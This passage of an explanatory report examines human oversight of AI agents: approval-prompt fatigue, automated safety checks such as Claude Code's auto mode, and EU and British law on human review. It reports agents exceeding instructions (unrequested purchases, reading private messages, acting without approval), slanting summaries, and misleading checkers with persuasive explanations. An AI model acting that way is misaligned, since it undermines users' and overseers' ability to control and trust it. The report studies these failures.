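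Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four choices. Any particular combination would then appear in about 6% of analyses (0.5⁴). If everyone's agent recommends the same combination and people follow it 86% of the time on each choice, that combination appears in about 55% (0.86⁴). A reader who saw over half the teams analyse the data in the same way would take this as strong support for the method, even though much of the agreement came from a single model. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned about such false consensus. For one client, an agent's arbitrary choice may be no worse than an analyst's. But analysts who all take the same advice no longer expose each other's assumptions by choosing differently.

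A second reviewer who uses the same model adds little in this situation, because they are likely to see the first reviewer's choices as natural. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where a model's leanings could determine decisions in the studies meant to check that model.

Alizadeh and colleagues provide evidence that agents don't always converge. They had Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each analyse the immigration data 20 times without human help. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per run, nearly three times as many as Codex. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones.

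The two findings are compatible. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every version that an agent ran, whereas the cooperative's analysts had to settle on one. An agent can try 53 versions and still recommend the same one each time. The agents in the immigration study also showed signs of shared habits. Codex used the standard form of linear regression in 95% of its runs, and when the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both departed from human practice in the same direction. How much agents converge probably depends on the task, since an open-ended question with hundreds of possible analyses leaves more room for variety than four choices with two options each.

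### Asking first, or arguing both sides

The researchers propose that an agent either ask for the user's view before giving its own or make the strongest case for each option. They did not test either remedy, but the trial gives some idea of how each might work.

Asking analysts for their view first would make them notice that they face a choice. That would help somewhat, since they let 39% of decisions pass without a view or a question. It would do less to protect the view they gave, because analysts who already had one abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The main benefit may be a record of what analysts thought beforehand, which would let an organisation see how often they switched and whether they always switched in the same direction.

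Having the agent argue both sides addresses the cause more directly, because the agent's influence came from presenting one case. It would not make the agent neutral. A model that leans towards yield per hectare may argue better for it without being told to, and whichever case comes first could anchor the analyst's judgement. Randomising the order would address the anchoring but not the difference in argument quality. Reading two arguments at every step also takes time, and analysts in a hurry might ask which option the agent recommends.

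Users can also leave the agent less to decide by making their requests more specific. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested how far an agent's conclusions about a health risk depended on whether the framing of the task fitted prior expectations. When the request was open-ended, the framing made a difference of 88 percentage points in how often the model GLM-5.2 reached a given conclusion. The gap fell to 72 points when the request specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the variables measured after exposure, which an analyst estimating that effect should leave out. More than half of the gap therefore remained, and users can give such precise instructions only if they already know which choices are difficult.

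Turner suggests adding a standing instruction to the file that a coding agent reads before it starts work, telling it to point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to be able to say how the conclusions would change under the alternatives before he signs an analysis. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions, which an agent can run quickly once it has written the code for one. If the service clears the threshold in 15 of them, the agent's leanings hardly matter. If it clears the threshold in eight, the analyst can tell the board which choices the answer depends on and let the board decide whether land or money matters more.

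The board should decide how it will interpret the 16 results before it sees them. In the immigration study, telling Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. An agent can run every version of an analysis and still slant the sentence that summarizes them, which may be all a busy client reads.

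## Consumer AI agents that ask their users for approval

The analysts' agent often made choices that its users did not know they had. Many agents also ask before they act, which gives the user an explicit chance to refuse. A coding agent might ask before it runs a command, a browsing agent before it submits a form, and a shopping agent before it pays. The user can typically allow the action once, allow all actions of that kind from then on, or refuse.

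Products differ in how often they ask for approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but still created an email draft without approval. They conclude that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated review that users can neither see nor control.

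The person approving a consumer agent's actions is also its customer, so refusing an action delays their own task. A prison official who overrules a risk score doesn't lose anything they wanted. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said it defeats the point of being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Users also approve steps they mostly did not choose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a Claude Code session, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message sets off about ten actions.

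### One harmful prompt in 500

Suppose one approval prompt in 500 is for a harmful action and a user sees 100 prompts a day. A harmful one then appears every five days on average, though about one ten-day stretch in seven has none. Someone who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. Because reading a prompt almost never changes the answer, people gradually stop reading them, which psychologists call habituation. A user who reads only one prompt in ten will read a harmful one about once every 50 days, too rarely to relearn the habit of reading.

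*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work with Claude Code and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. But even if they had refused three times as often, most of the dangerous commands would have gone through.

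The same article reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is much weaker evidence of inattention. In the illustration, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%, and a user who refused 3% would refuse 15 prompts for every harmful one. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but people also reject plans they simply don't like.

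Many users have stopped answering some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Developers' own accounts are less bleak. In a survey of 107 developers by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing on requests that look risky is sensible as long as the harmful ones are among them.

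### What a prompt would have to show

Some harmful approval requests look routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoices. A user could notice the problem only by knowing how the agent had made the file.

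Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and had each of them judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
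| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the fullest prompt, users saw their own restriction quoted, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows, linked to the logged events behind it. They had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the restriction. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence was uncertain (7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain). Stating the consequence also did not help with violations that depended on several steps, where people approved seven of 30 with the log and seven of 30 with the stated consequence.

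Better prompts take longer to read. The fullest prompt took about 17 seconds more than the short description, which adds up to nearly two and a half hours over 500 prompts. If one of those 500 requests were harmful, and the fullest prompt lowered the chance of approving it from 55% to 24%, users would spend about seven and a half extra hours reading for each harmful action prevented. That would be worthwhile to stop an agent from leaking a client's accounts, but not to stop it from overwriting a draft. The true figure is probably higher, because people who expect half of all requests to be harmful read more carefully than people who expect almost none to be.

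The source of the information shown to users matters as much as the amount. A user who sees only the agent's summary of an action has no independent basis for refusing it. If an agent has mistaken a shared folder for a private one, its summary will describe deleting the folder as harmless tidying. Hossain and colleagues therefore took their facts from separate software that records what the agent actually does. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the automated check that can replace its approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check does not receive the agent's explanations, because persuasive ones could lead it to make a bad decision. In tests, the check performed worse when it received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Human reviewers have at least as much reason not to rely on the agent's explanation alone.

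Many users can't tell what a raw command will do, so showing it to them does not solve the problem either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, such as naming a script without showing what it would change.

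### Travel insurance and lounge passes

Plain language helps less when the extra action seems useful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the extra actions and about 6% of the necessary ones.

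A second group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and overall blocked only about 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so differences between participants may explain part of the gap between groups. Setting rules may also have made people feel already protected. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

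Approving an unrequested action is not necessarily a mistake. Of the people who judged every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many real travellers would be glad of the call. But the agent chose what to offer, and a user who accepts a lounge pass they had not thought of is much like a dating-app user who approves a suggested match. An approval prompt can protect people from purchases they don't want, but it does little when they want something because the agent has just suggested it.

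### From approving to watching

Experienced users may be supervising agents differently rather than neglecting to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports part of this, since 69.2% of developers said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished.

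Interruptions are a poor measure of safety, although they show that someone is paying attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who no longer see approval prompts also have to interrupt to say things they could previously have said by refusing a request. The Decoder, summarising the same figures, said that experienced users don't intervene much more often. People who use a product for 750 sessions are probably those who trusted it most from the start, so the averages may exaggerate how much individuals change.

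When users watch the agent, it also no longer waits for their approval. This matters little if they can undo the action, such as a change to a file, but interrupting the agent cannot undo an email it has already sent. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because users can test and compare it before release. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about agents that book travel or handle money.

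### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that tedious prompts are only part of the problem. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The more work the agent does, the less practice users get at that work, and the less able they are to recognise a mistake. In the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which pointed out that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they must take over.

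Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when they train an agent, approvals from tired users will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make further careless approvals more likely. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis and does not show that it has happened.

The evidence for skill loss is suggestive and mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who feel distant from code they have to review, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well, though students failing to learn something is different from experts forgetting it. The decline in doctors' unaided tumour detection after months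 of working with AI is closer to evidence of skill loss, but those doctors were not supervising agents. The drop in catch rate within Anthropic's test sessions probably reflects boredom or habit, which a break might cure, rather than a loss of skill.

If skill does fade, the loss would matter, because Anthropic found that sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or above. A model judged both skill and success from the same transcripts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to follow agent users for months and measure how many planted errors they catch with and without regular practice on their own.

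The paper proposes changes for developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, ask them at risky moments what evidence would change their mind, and group related actions for users to review together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, plant known errors, and have people regularly do the work without AI. Recording a view first looks weak on its own, since people in the mock trials and the heart-sound study who did so often changed correct answers after seeing the machine's. Planted errors have better support, because they directly measure whether review works, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff.

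Most of the workplace measures don't help someone using an agent at home, who has no employer to arrange a rotation. The paper also recommends that overseers not benefit from the output they approve, but a person buying a flight through an agent always benefits from the purchase they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

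### Automated checks in place of prompts

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said of people who repeatedly approve agents' actions that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He prefers tightly limited permissions, automated safeguards, and records that trace each action to the person responsible for the agent. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and gains if customers can run agents without waiting for people. Amazon's guidance to developers, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, still recommends human review, but only for high-risk actions and with enough context for the reviewer to decide.

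In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. In this mode, a second model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test in which people refused 13.6%. In the illustration, a user would meet about 50 harmful prompts in 250 working days. At these rates, the user would approve about 43 of them, while the automated check would allow five or six.

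The check also raised few false alarms, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. If one action in 500 were harmful and both kinds of error mattered equally, that would still be too many by the break-even condition. But a false alarm usually requires only a retry, so the check can be well worth having.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and some of its evidence is weak. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out every session the system did not flag. The check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode does not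 replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

A more basic objection is that auto mode replaces one machine judgment with another, and the same company makes both the agent and the check. If the two models share a blind spot, the check will approve the agent's mistake. Adding an ordinary user would help little, at least on the test commands. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053, and the testers caught six of those.

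Users may be more useful for judging whether they approved an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Users know best what they meant by "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code). An agent could therefore ask them only about the few dangerous actions they may not have approved, which would leave them far fewer prompts to get used to. Some limits, such as a spending cap enforced by the payment system, need no judgment from the user or the model.

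In auto mode, Claude Code already goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Only blocked actions trigger this change, so a dangerous action that the check mistakes for an authorised one goes ahead without a prompt. Similarly, Clark County counts a ballot with a forged signature if its software scores the signature too high.

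## What European and British law requires of a human reviewer

Someone who lets an AI agent book their flights has no legal duty to check its work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties on organisations. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system professionally, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants. People who use AI for personal purposes aren't deployers, so the Act's oversight duties don't apply to them.

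These duties also apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of products such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, asylum and courts (Annex III). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Courts therefore have to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being automated.

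### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to enable reviewers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. It can build safeguards into the product, such as a screen that shows the evidence beside the score, or specify measures for the deployer to take.

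According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. But deployers can organise their own staff and resources as they choose, and neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. A bank that allows twenty seconds per file may be failing to give "necessary support", but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

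Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although someone can lose their liberty over a false match in these areas.

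How much a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each accepts 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 16%. If the same resemblances fool them both, both will accept 40%. The rule also increases wrong rejections. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they will reject almost 10%. The EDPS describes double review in which neither person knows the other's answer. This prevents one from copying the other, but both still start from the same machine match. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals watching the same aid.

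### What applies in December 2026

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Original start | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | May 2018 | In force |
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | In force |
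| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Oversight of Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | Starts 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from the oversight duties until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. But a private lender could buy a credit-scoring model in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and the duties would not apply as long as the design had not changed significantly. Few AI products go years without an update, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

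The amendment also weakened the one duty in force that directly concerns reviewers' knowledge. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

### The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat the article as merely a duty to display a notice. Warnings about AI errors have had mixed results in experiments, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still not recognise it in a particular case.

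The duty also falls only on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer can influence automation bias too, because it controls workload, training and how much time reviewers have. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to train and support reviewers should include helping them to recognise the bias. They also argue that a notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. In their view, a measure meets the duty only if it works, and biased decisions could be evidence of a breach. This is a sensible reading, but no court can enforce it until the duty applies.

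Proving the bias would be difficult. A single wrong approval is not enough, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. The parties may also disagree about whether the approval was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring system promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This breaks the provider's standard, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might read the applications and consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold.

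Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, for example by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias.

A provider worried about liability might design a system that makes reviewers too distrustful of it. Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a provider has less legal reason to worry about correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on all the relevant biases.

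Providers can also avoid Article 14 by concluding that their Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only improves work that a person has already completed. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not address. The tool is exempt only if it does not suggest answers. This condition matters because many people in the mock trials who had already judged a case correctly changed their answer after seeing the machine's.

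### Elections and manipulation

Annex III covers systems intended to sway the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to the output. The European Commission lists as examples a party's persuasive chatbot, software that targets political adverts, and apps that match voters with parties. It excludes neutral information services run for election authorities and software that only counts ballots.

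According to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), the Commission's guidelines were still a draft in September 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year. The draft seems to cover a general-purpose chatbot that has no safeguard against giving voting advice, but EPD finds it unclear how far this extends. The draft excludes recommender systems that happen to show political content, even though it accepts that they can influence opinions. A writing assistant whose training happens to slant its suggestions on the death penalty would presumably be excluded too, since nobody intends it to affect an election.

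A high-risk system can be used if it meets certain requirements, including human oversight, but the overseer works for the deployer. An employee who monitors a party's chatbot can stop it from making false claims about a rival's tax plans but cannot review the judgment of the voter it is persuading. Article 14 does not require anyone to protect that voter from automation bias.

Software that checks voters may not be covered either. EPD wants the guidelines to exclude systems that verify voter eligibility lists because their purpose is administrative, though it accepts that errors could affect who votes. By the same reasoning, signature software like Clark County's would probably fall outside the election category if a European election office used it, even though the office's reviewers could wrongly reject genuine ballots.

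Article 5's ban on some forms of manipulation is already in force. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour materially or have that effect. The distortion must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

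These conditions exclude most of the influence that researchers have measured. The bookselling chatbot that hid its intent was arguably deceptive, and readers chose sponsored titles nearly twice as often as with an ordinary search page. But receiving a different e-book is not significant harm. A hidden campaign to swing an election would be more serious. EPD's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* criticizes the Commission's guidelines on the ban for lacking concrete examples about elections. Proving that the campaign changed people's votes would also be hard without a comparison group, which usually only the company could create.

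### When a person's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

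The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to involve a person in name only. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most AI systems probably involve a person, and that these rules therefore do not protect the people those systems affect. Two European judgments from 2023 make it harder to avoid the rules by using a token reviewer.

One case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused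 a loan when the score was low.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that the ruling can apply even where the lender's employee has real power to decide. The score's accuracy does not matter either, because even a perfectly accurate score is decisive if it settles nearly every application.

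The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the second judgment in April 2023. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had sued to find out how the companies made decisions about them. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said specialists in its risk team had investigated each case. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, when Uber explained that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

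The appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. It also treated the fraud scores that Ola gave its drivers as automated decisions.

Both courts looked at what determined the outcome, not just whether someone had signed it off. The Uber ruling also shows that a company may have to prove that its reviewers meaningfully review decisions, which gives it a reason to keep records. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties under the AI Act. The GDPR also applies to simple scoring formulas that are not AI systems under the Act, and they think SCHUFA's formula is one of these.

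Both courts inferred the machine's influence from the pattern of refusals and from missing evidence about the reviewers, rather than measuring it in an experiment. A better-prepared company could submit evidence of qualified staff, generous time limits and written reasons. The analysts in Anthropic's trial would have looked like excellent reviewers on this evidence, although a coin flip had determined most of their choices.

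### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

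Under the same Act, an organisation no longer needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to automate most decisions, though strict limits remain where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most decisions, "meaningful human involvement" therefore now determines whether people get these safeguards, rather than whether the organisation may automate the decision.

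The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says human input "needs to be meaningful", as Wilson and colleagues note. Its guidance on AI says reviewers should not apply recommendations as a matter of routine. They should weigh each one against other information and have the authority and competence to reject it.

This guidance focuses on what the reviewer does, while SCHUFA focuses on how heavily the decision relies on the score, so the two can give different answers. Suppose a loan officer reads every file for ten minutes, has full authority to depart from the score, and follows it 97% of the time. The officer's involvement looks meaningful under the British guidance, but under SCHUFA a court might still find that the lender draws strongly on the score. The difference may be small, because British law requires attention to profiling, and British courts can take EU rulings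 into account even though recent ones do not bind them.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies cause harm as well as failing to help. Green writes, in a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, that they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

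The EDPS describes two cases that support this argument. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices. Performance targets rewarded them for issuing more notices, and many notices went out without proper review.

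Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them brought losses where the AI was better than the person and gains where the person was better. Wilson and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but the break-even formula predicts something similar. A team that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the person would have done without it.

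Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the law now requires much more than a person's presence. Articles 14 and 26 create duties about design, training and authority, so someone harmed by the Polish system could have cited the ban on overrides as a specific breach. Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers contributed.

The reply has some merit, but it depends on someone enforcing duties that do not start until December 2027. Even then, the rules would not justify using a worthless algorithm. The EDPS, which supports human oversight, agrees that relying on reviewers as the last safeguard risks legitimising defective systems, and says that systems which violate fundamental rights should be prohibited instead.

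*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Green's alternative, institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and evaluate it, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency before the system affects anyone, instead of on an injured person afterwards. Reviewers could still be needed, but an agency that wanted to rely on them would need evidence that they catch errors.

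### What effective review needs

The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge an output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. A Polish adviser whose manager prohibited overrides lacked that freedom, even if the software had an override button.

The fourth is easy to overlook. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from a fair system and some with advice from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving them more freedom to override a discriminatory recommendation would not have helped much if they saw no reason to object to it.

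The paper recommends training reviewers on real examples of the system's failures, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. It also recommends regular outside audits of how much reviewers rely on the system. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the system should prompt such an audit but cannot replace it. For example, Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, which could mean either that the tool was good or that the officers were inattentive.

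### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Airports use Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes, to check whether security screeners are paying attention. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells screeners whether they caught them. An organisation that reviews AI outputs could test its reviewers the same way with seeded errors, as long as it used invented cases or intercepted the planted outputs before they affected anyone.

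Suppose a bank plants 30 errors and its reviewers correct 12. The estimated catch rate is p = 12/30 = 40%, but another 30 errors could easily have given a different result. A standard 95% interval for a share measured on n cases is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 12 out of 30, this gives roughly 25% to 58%. At a machine error rate of 5% and a false override rate of 2%, the break-even catch rate is 38%. That falls within the range, so the bank cannot tell from the test whether its reviewers are above or below break-even.

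| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 30 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 120 of 300 | 40% | 35% to 46% |

A small test can still be useful if the result is far from the threshold, as with 18 out of 30. When the true rate is close to the threshold, even 300 planted errors are not enough. Distinguishing 40% from 38% would take about 2,300.

The bank also has to measure false overrides, which affect the answer even more. If its reviewers wrongly change six of 300 outputs known to be correct, the estimated false override rate is 2%, with an interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. The catch rate needed to break even is 19 times the false override rate, so it could be from 17% to 82%. A bank that planted only errors would miss this uncertainty and would reward reviewers who reject everything.

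A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, with one planted error per 100 cases, needs about 60 working days to see 30 planted errors. Ten reviewers would see 300 in that time, but one who approves everything could go unnoticed in the combined result. The interval would also be too narrow if the reviewers differ a lot from one another, because 30 errors seen by one inattentive person give less information about the whole team than 30 errors seen by 30 people.

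The planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught far more typing mistakes than conceptual errors, so a bank could largely determine the result by choosing which kind to plant. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, because it makes errors more common. If the machine is normally wrong in 1% of cases, planting one error per 100 cases roughly doubles the number of wrong outputs.

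Testing reviewers with seeded errors also requires an agreed right answer. An employer could plant a recommendation to reject an applicant for lacking a licence that is plainly in the file, and count how many reviewers notice. It could not use this method to test whether reviewers recognise an unfair shortlist if its managers disagree about what fairness requires.

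## Proposals for meaningful human control

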